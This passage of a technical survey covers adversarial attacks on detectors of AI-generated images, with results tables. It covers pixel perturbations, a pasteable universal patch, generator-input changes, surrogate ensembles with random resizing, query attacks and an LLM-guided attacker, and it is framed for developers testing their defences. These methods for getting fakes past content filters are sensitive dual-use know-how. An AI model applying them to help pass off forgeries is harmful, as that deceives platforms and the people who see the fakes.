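**Fixed budget.** The second attack limits the change in advance and lowers the score as far as possible within that limit. Flipping the lowest bit of 40% of the pixels cut the AUC from 0.966 to 0.27, and flipping it in every pixel cut the AUC to 0.0005. The 40% is not directly comparable to the 4% of the first attack, which searches each picture for the pixels that matter most and is measured by how many fakes cross one threshold, while AUC covers all thresholds.

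**One patch for all images.** The first two attacks need a new calculation for each image. For the third, Carlini and Farid computed a single square of noise, 24 × 24 pixels or about 1% of the picture, that a forger can paste onto any fake to lower the detector's score on average. They optimised it on 5,000 images kept out of the test, and it cut the AUC from 0.966 to 0.085. The square is plainly visible, so it would suit a forger who has to get past an automatic filter but not a human moderator.

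**A change inside the generator.** StyleGAN builds a face from two inputs, one for broad attributes such as pose and hair length and another for fine ones such as freckles. Carlini and Farid used gradients through the detector and generator to search for a single setting of the second input that would make the detector rate the faces as real, whatever the first input was. This lowered the detector's AUC from 0.99 to 0.17. The new faces differ slightly from those the generator would otherwise have produced, but they look just as realistic. The attack needs no perturbation budget because nobody has seen an original to compare the faces with.

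**An attack built on another detector.** The last attack is the black-box one that they built on a weaker surrogate. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 with an AUC of 0.85, and changes of up to 1/255 per value reduced that to 0.003. The same altered pictures then transferred to the detector of Wang and colleagues, with the result in the last row of this table:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | AUC before | AUC after |
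|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Lowest bit of 40% of pixels | 0.966 | 0.27 |
| Patch | One visible square, the same for every picture | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| Generator input | Fine attributes of StyleGAN faces | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Transfer | Values by up to 1/255, using a surrogate | 0.96 | 0.22 |

Only the 40% version of the second attack is weaker than the transferred attack, but Carlini and Farid consider the transferred attack the most realistic. The patch is arguably the most worrying for anyone who publishes a detector's weights, because one person can compute it and others can paste it onto their own fakes without technical knowledge.

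### Newer detectors do no better

These results come from two early detectors of GAN images, and later detectors rely on other cues. Zhang and colleagues attacked four detectors before testing any defence on them. CNNSpot is the design of Wang and colleagues, and UnivFD is the classifier on CLIP features. FreqNet concentrates on high-frequency patterns, and NPR on the relations between neighbouring pixels. The researchers trained and tested the detectors on ProGAN images and then on GenImage, a collection that covers eight GAN and diffusion generators. These are the accuracies on ProGAN:

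| Detector | No attack | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 1/255 | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | FAB, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 99.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.85% |
| UnivFD | 98.76% | 0% | 0.39% | 0.05% | 58.61% |
| FreqNet | 95.78% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.14% | 95.78% |
| NPR | 95.68% | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 50.74% |

On GenImage, accuracy fell from between 91.8% and 95.8% to at most 0.29% under PGD at 8/255. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, did about as much damage as PGD on both datasets. The detectors also failed at 1/255, which is more telling because 8/255 allows relatively large changes, and a detector that fails there could still resist smaller ones.

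The Carlini-Wagner column is not directly comparable with the PGD columns, because Zhang and colleagues did not limit how much that attack could change each pixel value. With a margin of κ = 0 instead of 10, the attack was weaker, and UnivFD still classified 31% of the attacked ProGAN images correctly. This is probably because an image that stops just past the threshold can easily cross back over it, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

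FAB is another attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the detector. It did not lower FreqNet's accuracy at all, while PGD fooled the same detector on more than 99.9% of images. A developer who had run only FAB would have concluded that FreqNet was robust. Running several attacks and reporting the worst result for each detector guards against this mistake.

Other groups have found the same collapse. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports that PGD at 8/255 defeated UnivFD, FreqNet and NPR, and made FatFormer and C2P-CLIP misclassify nearly every image. The paper proposes a rival method that can decline to answer, so showing the older detectors failing helps its case, but its results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues on the three detectors that both tested.

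Detectors based on reconstruction also fail when attacked. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tests DIRE, AEROBLADE and LaRE² on four sets of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, each set with a different diffusion generator. A 100-step PGD attack at 8/255 with an adaptive step size reduced accuracy to nearly 0% in every case.

*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial exception. It tested detectors made by training a small two-layer classifier on top of each of three large pretrained image networks, which were left unchanged. The attack was white-box PGD at 8/255, run on images from nine sources, including versions of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. For the detectors based on CLIP and Swin, the AUC fell to 0.00, and the attack succeeded on every image they had classified correctly. For the detector based on DINOv2, a network trained on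 images without labels, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.32, and the attack succeeded on 62% of images.

Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 learns the structure of objects instead of surface texture, so its output changes more smoothly and gives an attacker weaker gradients. This explanation is plausible but untested, and weak gradients may only slow an attacker down. Their PGD ran for at most 14 steps, compared with 100 in *Fragile Reconstruction*, so a longer attack might close much of the gap. Even at 14 steps, the DINOv2 detector did worse than guessing.

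## Simulating an attacker who cannot see the detector

Most forgers have no copy of a platform's detector, so they have to work from a surrogate, as Carlini and Farid did, or from the real detector's outputs. Developers can easily simulate both approaches because published detectors can be downloaded. The results vary far more than those of white-box attacks. In different experiments, attackers without access have fooled a detector on almost every fake or on about 3% of them, and much of the difference seems to depend on how closely the surrogate resembled the target.

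### Why an attack on one detector can fool another

The toy linear detector of the previous section also helps to explain transfer. Suppose the target and the surrogate each multiply the 150,528 values of a picture by weights of size 0.002, and the two sets of weights have the same sign for a share p of the values. The attacker moves every value against the surrogate's weight. This lowers the target's logit where the signs agree and raises it where they differ, so the total effect is

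drop in logit = ε · m · n · (2p − 1),

where m is the size of the weights and n the number of values. If the two detectors had nothing in common, p would be 0.5 and the target's logit would stay where it was. At a budget of 8/255 the product ε · m · n is 9.4, so a fake with a logit of +1 passes once p exceeds about 55%. At 1/255 the surrogate has to match about 92% of the signs. An attacker with a large budget therefore needs a surrogate that is only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting the target's weights.

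Real detectors tend to agree more than chance would suggest because they learn the same task, often from the same images. In *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024) mapped which wave patterns in a picture most affect each detector's answer. The maps looked much alike for CNNSpot and two detectors with other network designs, DenseNet and Swin. An attack built on CNNSpot fooled the other two on 98.0% and 94.8% of images. It succeeded on only 51.5% of images against a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into patches and compares each patch with all the others. The transformer's map overlapped less with that of CNNSpot, a convolutional network (CNN) that slides small filters across the picture.

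### Five simulations

Mavali and colleagues compared five ways of simulating an attacker without access to the detector. In the simplest, they ran PGD on one surrogate and tested the resulting images on the target. This attack tends to overfit because PGD follows every peculiarity of the surrogate's gradients, including those the target doesn't share.

An ensemble attack averages the gradients of several surrogates at each step. In the toy example, suppose that each of three surrogates matches the target on 55% of signs and that their mistakes are independent. Attacking with one surrogate lowers the target's logit from +1 to +0.06, which is not quite enough to evade detection. An attacker who follows the majority of the three gets 57.5% of the signs right and lowers the logit to −0.41. Mavali and colleagues attacked three of their four detectors together, tested the images on the fourth,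 and repeated this for each detector in turn, so that the target was never one of the surrogates.

The third simulation, called the Diverse Input attack, applies random transformations such as resizing to the image before each gradient calculation. The perturbation then can't depend on exact pixel positions, so it has to work on many slightly different versions of the image.

A universal perturbation is one pattern for all images. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises the average loss over many pictures x,

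average of L(f(x + δ), y), with no value of δ larger than ε,

and can then add it to any new picture without further computation. Mavali and colleagues computed it on the ensemble. They used 50 steps, compared with 10 for the other surrogate attacks, because the problem is harder.

The fifth simulation needs no surrogate. The attacker picks a random direction u, sends the detector two copies of the picture that differ slightly along it, and estimates the slope from the two scores:

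slope along u ≈ [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] / 2σ.

Combining many such slopes gives a rough gradient. Mavali and colleagues allowed up to 500 queries per picture, which is few for a picture with 150,528 values. In the toy detector, 500 queries would cover 250 directions and give the correct sign for about 51.6% of the values. Using the whole 8/255 budget on that estimate would lower the logit by only about 0.3. Lowering the logit from +1 to 0 would take roughly 5,300 queries.

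### What happened to four detectors

Mavali and colleagues ran all five attacks at 8/255 against the detectors UnivFD, Corvi and two versions of DRCT. One DRCT version uses CLIP, and the other, DRCT-ConvB, uses a modern convolutional network. Corvi is a ResNet-50 that preserves fine detail by skipping the usual shrinking of the picture in its first layers. The test set had 1,500 images in three equal parts: Stable Diffusion 1.4, GPT-4o, and a collection called Chameleon, whose fakes human judges had mistaken for real. Half the images in each part were real photographs, and the researchers altered these as well as the fakes.

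On the Stable Diffusion images, where the detectors start out strongest, the average AUC fell from 0.980 to 0.586 with one surrogate, 0.234 with the ensemble, and 0.041 with random resizing added. The averages hide very different pairs. Each row below is a detector under attack, and the columns give the surrogate:

| Target | No attack | UnivFD | DRCT-CLIP | DRCT-ConvB | Corvi | Other three | Other three, with resizing |
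|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.959 | – | 0.159 | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DRCT-CLIP | 0.973 | 0.087 | – | 0.646 | 0.728 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| DRCT-ConvB | 0.988 | 0.756 | 0.248 | – | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.015 |
| Corvi | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.963 | – | 0.846 | 0.144 |

The two detectors that use CLIP have almost no defence against attacks built on each other. CLIP is public, so an attacker who guesses that a platform's detector uses it already has most of a copy of that detector. Calling this attack "black-box" therefore understates what the attacker knows.

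An attack can also transfer from one detector to another but not back. Images that Mavali and colleagues built on Corvi reduced DRCT-ConvB's AUC to 0.014, while images built on DRCT-ConvB left Corvi's AUC at 0.963. If Corvi's developers had tested it with images built on each of the other three detectors in turn, they would have measured an AUC of at least 0.940 each time and might have concluded that it was robust. However, the ensemble with resizing reduced Corvi's AUC to 0.144, and PGD applied directly to Corvi also worked.

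Against DRCT-ConvB, the plain ensemble did slightly worse than Corvi alone (0.081 compared with 0.014). The ensemble helps because an attacker usually doesn't know which surrogate is best, but one who did would do well to use it alone.

The universal pattern reduced the average AUC on these images to 0.469, slightly lower than the single surrogate did. The query attack was the weakest, with an average AUC of 0.649 across all three image sets. Mavali and colleagues attribute its weakness to the small number of queries. They may have understated this threat, since an attacker with time and several accounts could send many more than 500 queries. But the attack requires numerical scores, and a platform can notice hundreds of near-identical uploads more easily than a single picture.

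The ensemble with resizing was just as effective on the other two image sets, cutting the average AUC from 0.706 to 0.003 on Chameleon and from 0.940 to 0.015 on GPT-4o images. A summary table in a later revision of the paper lists averages over the three sets of 0.001 for the plain ensemble and 0.000 with resizing, while the running text and the breakdown by image set give 0.140 and 0.020. The order of the five attacks is the same either way.

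All four detectors used the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 training images. This is case C3 in the DUMB scheme, where models with different architectures share training data, and it is one of the easier cases for an attacker. The experiment gives a good estimate of a forger's chances against a platform that trained its detector on a standard public dataset, but it probably overstates the danger to a platform that trained on its own data.

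### After the platform has processed the picture

The two strengths of simulated processing described earlier, medium and heavy, weakened every surrogate attack to some degree. These are the average AUCs on the Stable Diffusion images:

| Attack | No processing | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surrogate | 0.586 | 0.656 | 0.602 |
| Ensemble | 0.234 | 0.498 | 0.579 |
| Ensemble with resizing | 0.041 | 0.113 | 0.478 |
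| Universal pattern | 0.469 | 0.571 | 0.575 |

Random resizing helps the attacker most at the medium setting, which is the closest to what social networks do. Mavali and colleagues suggest that the perturbation survives shrinking because the attacker shrank and enlarged the picture while computing the perturbation. The universal pattern is fragile, as expected, because it doesn't fit any picture exactly.

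The heavy column is harder to interpret because heavy processing reduces detection accuracy even without an attack. Averaged over the three image sets, the AUC on unattacked images fell from 0.875 to 0.801 after medium processing and to 0.666 after heavy processing. With the resizing attack, the corresponding averages were 0.020, 0.087 and 0.435. At the heavy setting, processing therefore accounts for about as much of the loss as the attack does.

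Detectors differ in how much of their failure comes from image processing and how much from the attack. Heavy processing alone lowered DRCT-ConvB's score to 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, so an attack could do little further damage. UnivFD scored 0.897 on images that were processed but not attacked, and 0.479 when the images were also attacked. A developer who tests only on images that are both attacked and processed would see similar failures in the two detectors, and could not tell that DRCT-ConvB's was mostly due to blur and compression and UnivFD's mostly due to the attack.

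### How much the pictures suffer

The strongest attack also did the most visible damage. Mavali and colleagues measured it with PSNR, with LPIPS and with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure and equals 1 for identical pictures:

| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surrogate | 33.97 dB | 0.917 | 0.093 |
| Ensemble | 34.07 dB | 0.921 | 0.092 |
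| Ensemble with resizing | 31.63 dB | 0.871 | 0.161 |
| Universal pattern | 32.48 dB | 0.875 | 0.156 |
| Queries | 49.52 dB | 0.943 | 0.053 |

The plain ensemble is much more effective than a single surrogate and does not reduce image quality any further. Adding random resizing brings the PSNR to within about 1.6 dB of the lowest value that a budget of 8/255 allows, so the attack uses most of its budget across most of the picture. Mavali and colleagues also tried 4/255 and 16/255. Larger budgets reduced quality steeply but made most of the attacks only slightly more effective, and the team concluded that the method of attack matters more than the size of the change. Developers who simulate these attackers should therefore improve their surrogates before they raise the budget.

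### A commercial detector

Tests on published detectors don't show whether a commercial product with an unknown design and private training data would hold up better. HIVE, one such product, did hold up better, but only partly. Mavali and colleagues built perturbations on all four of their detectors, with random resizing, and then sent HIVE 200 images through its free web page, 100 from the Stable Diffusion set and 100 from Chameleon. The page's rate limits kept the sample small.

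Before the attack, HIVE had an average AUC of 0.990, far higher than that of the academic detectors. The attack lowered it to 0.870 at 4/255 and 0.766 at 8/255, whereas it lowered the AUC of every published detector close to zero.

The attack mainly reduced accuracy on real photographs, and half the perturbation budget caused most of the drop. At HIVE's recommended threshold of 0.9, a perturbation of 4/255 lowered accuracy on real photographs to 61%, while accuracy on fakes was 88%. HIVE caught 86% of the Chameleon fakes at 4/255 but 92% at 8/255, which matches its rate without any attack. The later revision of the paper reports 72% and 82% for these images, which also shows a recovery at the larger perturbation.

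This is a modest gain for a forger. If each upload had an independent chance of passing, the drop in detection from 96% to 84% at 8/255 would cut the average number of uploads needed to get one fake through from 25 to about six. Someone who wants to discredit genuine photographs gains much more, because the detector labeled nearly half of the altered photographs as fake. The AUC of 0.766 combines the results for both attackers, so it doesn't describe either one very well.

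Mavali and colleagues told HIVE about the weakness before they published, and HIVE's team confirmed that the results were valid. From results like these, the company's developers can learn that unfamiliar noise on real photographs often causes false alarms, which they can address by adding noisy photographs, labeled as real, to the training data.

### Making one surrogate behave like many

An ensemble needs several good detectors, and training them takes time. Diao and colleagues tried to get the same benefit from a single surrogate with their frequency-based post-train Bayesian attack (FPBA), which adds variety in two places.

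One is the picture. The attack adds a little noise ξ, rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, and turns the result back into a picture:

Γ(x) = DCT⁻¹(M ⊙ DCT(x + ξ)).

M holds the random numbers and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Different detectors rely on different frequencies, so reweighting the frequencies at random makes one surrogate respond somewhat as other detectors would. At each step, the attack averages the gradients over several randomly reweighted copies of the picture and adds the gradient of the unmodified picture.

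Diao and colleagues also vary the surrogate's final stage. They leave the trained network unchanged and attach three very small networks to its features, so only the small networks need training. In the Bayesian part of the method, they draw the small networks' weights from the range of values that fit the training data about equally well. The attack must then fool all three versions at once.

With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 10 steps, FPBA fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images and other detectors on 50.5% on average, compared with 42.1% on other detectors for PGD. Choosing a good surrogate made a larger difference. On ProGAN images, FPBA attacks built on CNNSpot fooled other detectors 69.2% of the time on average, while those built on MobileNet, a small network intended for phones, did so only 34.3% of the time.

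Combining very different surrogates can also weaken an attack. An existing ensemble method, SVRE, reached 56.0% with CNNSpot, MobileNet and a vision transformer, but only 14.6% when a frequency-based detector replaced MobileNet. Diao and colleagues suspect that averaging models with such different decision rules weakens the attack on each of them. Mavali and colleagues had no frequency-based detector in their ensemble, so their result doesn't conflict with this one.

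The headline figure of 50.5% needs some care. Diao and colleagues attacked real and fake images together, and on a balanced set an attack that makes a detector answer "real" every time scores exactly 50%. Their separate counts for attacks from CNNSpot reveal several cases close to this:

| Target | Real photographs misjudged | Fakes misjudged | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqMask | 96.7% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
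| GramNet | 76.4% | 99.2% | 87.8% |
| LGrad | 14.6% | 85.8% | 50.2% |
| FreqNet | 5.8% | 88.4% | 47.1% |
| UnivFD | 31.5% | 1.7% | 16.6% |

For a forger's purposes, the attack almost completely defeats LGrad and FreqNet, although the combined rate is about half. It barely affects UnivFD, but an attack crafted on another CLIP detector reduced the same design to an AUC of 0.159. Both UnivFD results depend on the surrogate, so neither describes its robustness in general.

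Diao and colleagues found that iterative attacks that start exactly at the original picture did much worse than PGD, which starts at a random point nearby. The cause appears to be gradient masking, meaning that the detector's gradients are close to zero around the original picture and give the attacker no direction, although adversarial examples exist a short distance away. Adding a random start to one of the weaker attacks raised its average transfer rate from 40.4% to 58.6%. Developers who simulate attacks without a random start could mistake gradient masking for robustness.

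### Aiming at the middle of the network

FPBA still targets the surrogate's final output. In *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead attack features from the surrogate's middle layers, on the theory that different detectors share more there than in their last layers.

Their method, DuFIA, first measures how much each feature matters to the verdict. It does this on dimmed copies of the picture and on a copy with randomly reweighted frequencies, and averages the two measurements into a set of weights λ. Features that matter only because of some quirk of the surrogate should lose importance when the picture changes slightly, so the average favours features that other detectors are likely to use too. The attack then changes the picture so as to maximise

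sum of λ ⊙ h(x′),

where h(x′) stands for the features of the altered picture. The weights come from the original and stay fixed, because recomputing them at every step would tie them more and more closely to the surrogate.

Zhu and colleagues used UnivFD as the surrogate and measured accuracy over 19 test sets at 8/255. "Momentum attack" stands for MI-FGSM, which repeats the FGSM step and carries part of each earlier gradient into the next:

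| Target | No attack | Momentum attack | DuFIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.861 | 0.386 | 0.377 |
| DRCT | 0.767 | 0.517 | 0.376 |
| Cozz | 0.677 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| Rajan | 0.599 | 0.551 | 0.547 |
| Corvi | 0.592 | 0.514 | 0.495 |

DuFIA has the lowest figure in every row, but only the gap on DRCT is large. Rajan and Corvi, the two detectors that seem to resist best, were right on only about 60% of images before the attack, so they had little accuracy to lose. RINE, the most accurate of the five, uses features from several layers of CLIP, which is also the basis of the surrogate. It lost the most accuracy relative to its starting point, and JPEG compression didn't restore it. On CycleGAN images compressed at JPEG quality 30, RINE was right 88.5% of the time without the DuFIA perturbation and 55.1% of the time with it.

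DuFIA is most useful to defenders for testing detectors that share a public backbone. It is less useful for testing a detector with an unrelated design, because a plain momentum attack gives nearly the same result.

### A contest with two hidden detectors

Researchers who propose an attack also choose the detectors they test it on, which may make the attack look stronger than it is. The AADD-2025 challenge at the ACM Multimedia conference removed this choice. *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 teams altered the same set of fakes, made by GANs and diffusion models, to fool four detectors. The teams had access to two of them, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121. The organisers withheld the other two, a vision transformer and a second DenseNet that works on DCT frequencies, until the final evaluation.

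For each detector it fooled, a fake earned points equal to its structural similarity (SSIM) to the original. With 1,403 fakes and four detectors, the maximum score was 5,612. The top three teams scored 2,740, 2,709 and 2,679. A team that used invisible changes to fool both known detectors every time, but never fooled the two hidden ones, would have scored 2,806 and won.

The third-placed team came close to simulating such an attacker. In *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025*, Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025) fooled the known detectors on 98.6% and 98.0% of the images, but the hidden transformer on only 45 of 1,403 (3.2%) and the frequency detector on 54 (3.8%). Training a surrogate vision transformer with the same architecture as the hidden one hardly helped. For the larger images they also used random resizing, with a mean SSIM of 0.869, almost the same as that of the attack with which Mavali and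 colleagues reduced detectors to an AUC near zero.

Göller and colleagues suspect that the training data made the difference. Their surrogate had learned real faces only from FFHQ, while the hidden detectors had also trained on CelebA. In the DUMB scheme, the transformer is roughly case C5, the same architecture with different data. The comparison with Mavali and colleagues is imperfect because the contest counted only fakes that crossed the threshold, and an attack can lower a score considerably without crossing it. The team had also kept its changes to the smaller images very faint to protect the SSIM, and only five of those 710 images fooled the transformer.

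Battiato and colleagues conclude that attacking a generator's compressed representation of the picture, as the winning team did, works better than attacking pixels. The scores are weak evidence for this, because first and third place are 61 points apart out of a possible 5,612 and the scoring rewards faint changes as well as transfer. The contest is more informative about defence, because a detector with an undisclosed design and partly private training data stopped most of a competent attack that its developers had never seen. This protection lasts only while the attacker lacks a similar collection of photographs.

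### Letting language models run the attack

*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) returned to the contest images with an automated attacker. A vision-language model first describes the fake face and marks regions where a perturbation might be most effective. A language model then chooses the starting settings for five attacks. One changes many pixels slightly, one changes a few pixels, one bends the picture, one uses random frequency changes, and one shuffles and rotates blocks while computing gradients. After each round, the language model adjusts the settings based on the results against three convolutional surrogates.

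A random search, not the language models, combines the five perturbations. It looks for the best weighted average, scoring each mixture only by its SSIM and its results on the surrogates. The researchers test only the finished image on the hidden targets, once, to count successes.

On 713 lower-quality fakes, the finished pictures fooled a hidden vision transformer 44.3% of the time and a hidden Swin network 40.8% of the time. These are the success rates on the transformer for some of the alternatives, with the mean SSIM of the pictures that got through:

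| Attack | Success on the transformer | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing (DI-FGSM) | 3.8% | 0.846 |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 6.8% | 0.743 |
| AutoAttack's version of PGD | 19.6% | 0.559 |
| ARMOR, the earlier version | 39.6% | 0.698 |
| ARMOR++ | 44.3% | 0.691 |

All of these attacks fooled at least one surrogate on nearly every image, so a developer cannot judge transfer from success on surrogates. On higher-quality fakes, ARMOR++ reached 32.1%.

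Part of ARMOR++'s lead over the conventional attacks may come from its larger perturbation budget. It starts at up to 16/255 or raises its limit towards that value when it stops making progress, while the conventional attacks stay at 8/255. The budget can't explain the whole lead, because AutoAttack damaged the pictures more, as measured by SSIM, yet transferred less than half as often. Still, an SSIM of 0.69 means the pictures differ clearly from the originals, so a forger who cares about appearance might reject many of them.

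The comparison with the earlier ARMOR is fairer because both systems use language models, and the gain is 4.7 percentage points. On 200 fakes from a different collection, the gain was 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

Korgialas and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Success fell from 44.3% to 21.8% without the vision-language model's description, and to 28.7% without the language model's adjustments. Replacing the search for the best mixture with a plain average reduced it to 10.4%, but that variant also used fixed settings, so the drop overstates the effect of removing the search. The language models help, but the search for a good mixture seems to matter at least as much.

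The gap between 44% here and 3% for Göller and colleagues on a transformer of the same type also has a simpler cause. Korgialas and colleagues trained their surrogates and targets on the same images, and all the networks started from the same kind of public pretrained weights. Göller and colleagues had to guess which data the hidden detectors had been trained on.

ARMOR++ is a demanding test of a finished detector. Retraining the transformer on PGD examples (see the section on adversarial training) lowered the success rate of ARMOR++ from 44.3% to 19.8% and that of AutoAttack's PGD from 19.6% to 6.1%. A developer who had tested the retrained detector only with AutoAttack's PGD would have underestimated its vulnerability by about a factor of three. Korgialas and colleagues did not redesign ARMOR++ for the retrained detector, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more than 19.8% of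 the time.

Attacking one picture this way takes about 75 seconds on a high-end graphics card, not counting the language models, so testing a detector on 1,000 fakes takes about 21 hours. Attacking a training set of 720,000 images, the size Wang and colleagues used, would take one card 625 days, so developers have to use faster attacks such as PGD for training.

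## What successful attacks show about the cues detectors use

When a fake gets past a detector, the detector's developers can compare the image before and after the attack. Whatever the attack removed or imitated may be the cue the detector relied on. But small changes can fool almost any neural network, including those unrelated to fakes, so developers need a baseline for comparison before they can attribute the failure to a particular cue.

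### Compared with ordinary image recognition

To estimate how sensitive detectors are, Carlini and Farid compared the detector of Wang and colleagues with the same network design trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into everyday categories. A change with a Euclidean length of 0.02 got half of the fakes past the detector, while reducing the ImageNet network to chance took a change more than 16 times as long. Elsewhere they put the ratio at roughly 10, so only its order of magnitude is dependable.

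Ordinary networks are also very easy to fool. A change of length 0.32 (16 times 0.02) is enough, and spread evenly over the picture, it moves each colour value by about a fifth of one step. Only the extra factor of 10 to 16 by which detectors are easier to fool needs an explanation specific to fake detection.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the difference inside the network, in their comparison with dogs and cats. They trained one ResNet-50 on ProGAN images, another on GenImage and a third on the animals, and attacked each with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. For every picture they measured

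‖Z(x′) − Z(x)‖₂,

the distance between the network's internal features Z before and after the attack. The distance was larger for fake detection even at small budgets. Successful attacks accounted for most of it, and pictures that the network still classified correctly moved much less.

Classifying dogs and cats is a fairer comparison than ImageNet because, like fake detection, it has two possible answers. But the shift is measured as a raw distance, so a network with larger feature values will show a larger shift for the same relative change. The result therefore supports the idea that detectors are unusually sensitive, but it doesn't measure by how much.

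Carlini and Farid found it harder to make a detector flag real photographs as fake than to make it accept fakes as real. This fits the argument of Ojha and colleagues that such a detector checks only for a generator's fingerprint, since damaging a fingerprint is probably easier than forging one.

### A grid in the average perturbation

To find out why the detector was so sensitive, Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations that fooled it on 2,000 StyleGAN images. Averaging cancels what varies between perturbations, so mainly their shared features remain. The average showed a highly regular pattern that lined up with the grid of 8 × 8 pixel blocks used in JPEG compression. JPEG compresses each block separately, which leaves faint seams between them. They suspected a JPEG artefact in the training data but had not confirmed it.

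Later work makes the suspicion plausible. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six datasets used to train or test detectors, including the one Wang and colleagues used. In all six, all or most of the real photographs were JPEGs, while the fakes were lossless PNGs. A network trained on such data can score well by learning to recognise JPEG compression.

Grommelt and colleagues tested this on GenImage, whose photographs come from ImageNet. Compressing the fakes made detectors call them real, even at the high JPEG quality of 95. That alone proves little, because compression may also destroy a generator's traces. They therefore took uncompressed photographs of real faces, which have no such traces to destroy, and gave them to a detector trained on Midjourney fakes:

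| Real photographs saved as | Share the detector called real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

Compression changed this detector's verdict on real pictures, so it was partly detecting JPEG compression. Image size had a similar effect. A detector trained on BigGAN's fakes, which measure 128 × 128 pixels, recognised most photographs as real but misjudged very small ones.

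The evidence is weaker for the detector that Carlini and Farid attacked. Its AUC stayed above 0.94 after compression and blur, whereas compressing the fakes would have fooled a detector that simply treated compressed pictures as real. The grid may also have come from the random compression used in that detector's training. Grommelt and colleagues point out that such compression narrows the difference between photographs and fakes without removing it, because the photographs go through JPEG twice and the fakes only once.

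The average can also make the grid look more important than it is. If the parts that vary between pictures are independent, averaging over 2,000 pictures shrinks those parts by a factor of about 45. A shared pattern only a tenth as strong as those parts would then be more than four times as strong as what remains of them. Adding only the average pattern to new fakes and measuring how far the score falls would show how much the detector depends on it.

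### Which frequencies the attack changes

Researchers can also summarise many perturbations by measuring how much of their strength lies in broad patterns (low frequencies) and how much in fine ones (high frequencies). *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) did this for several attacks and detectors. Perturbations against convolutional networks were strongest at medium-high frequencies, and those against CLIP-based detectors at medium-low ones. The paper uses this difference to explain why passing a fake through an autoencoder works well against convolutional detectors but hardly affects CLIP-based ones.

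Attack noise concentrated at some frequency may come from the network's design and earlier training rather than from a forensic cue. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) studied attacks on CLIP itself, with no fake detection involved, and found that they depended on mid-to-high frequencies even at a perturbation budget of 1/255. To attribute the concentration to a forensic cue, developers would have to attack the same network trained for an ordinary task and compare the two noise spectra.

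### Matching the statistics of photographs

Some researchers start from a suspected cue and build an attack around it. *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency* (Hou, Guo and colleagues, 2023) starts from three known differences between GAN images and photographs. Some GANs produce no fully bright or very dark areas, many leave too much energy in the high frequencies, and some leave regular spots in the frequency spectrum.

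Their attack, StatAttack, counters these differences with three changes that also occur in ordinary photography:

- Exposure brightens or darkens regions of the face, with a smoothness term so that neighbouring pixels get similar treatment.
- Blur softens each part of the picture by a different amount.
- Noise adds small changes to individual pixels, within a limit.

The attack tunes all three to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between a set of fakes and a set of photographs. MMD measures how much the distributions of two sets differ and is zero when they match. Hou and colleagues compute it on the features of a surrogate detector, so the attack moves the whole set of fakes towards the photographs, whereas an ordinary attack pushes each fake over the threshold separately.

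The attacks were built on a ResNet-50 and tested on detectors with other designs. On ProGAN faces, StatAttack fooled EfficientNet 72.8% of the time and DenseNet 78.4%, compared with 13.2% and 20.1% for PGD at 8/255. The comparison somewhat favours StatAttack, because the limit on pixel changes applies to its noise but not to its changes to exposure and blur.

They then ran the attack with some of the changes switched off, again building it on the ResNet. These are the success rates on detectors the attack had not used. The last two columns are detectors that work on frequencies, and DCTA is the one by Frank and colleagues:

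| Changes used | EfficientNet | DenseNet | MobileNet | DCTA | DFTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 22.5% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Exposure only | 26.8% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 11.4% | 14.2% |
| Blur only | 10.3% | 11.7% | 16.5% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Noise and exposure | 57.1% | 70.3% | 65.4% | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| Exposure and blur | 37.5% | 31.0% | 43.4% | 17.1% | 20.5% |

Blur reduces excess high frequencies, but on its own it was the weakest of the three changes against the three pixel detectors, which suggests that they did not rely mainly on that excess. Changing the exposure worked on every detector, so brightness is a likely cue for all of them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the three changes have no common scale and the blur may have been milder.

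The attacked fakes came to resemble photographs in the ResNet's representation, but frequency detectors could still usually tell the two apart. In the main experiments, attacks built on the ResNet fooled the frequency detectors DCTA and DFTD at most 19.5% and 25.6% of the time, respectively.

### Removing traces without consulting a detector

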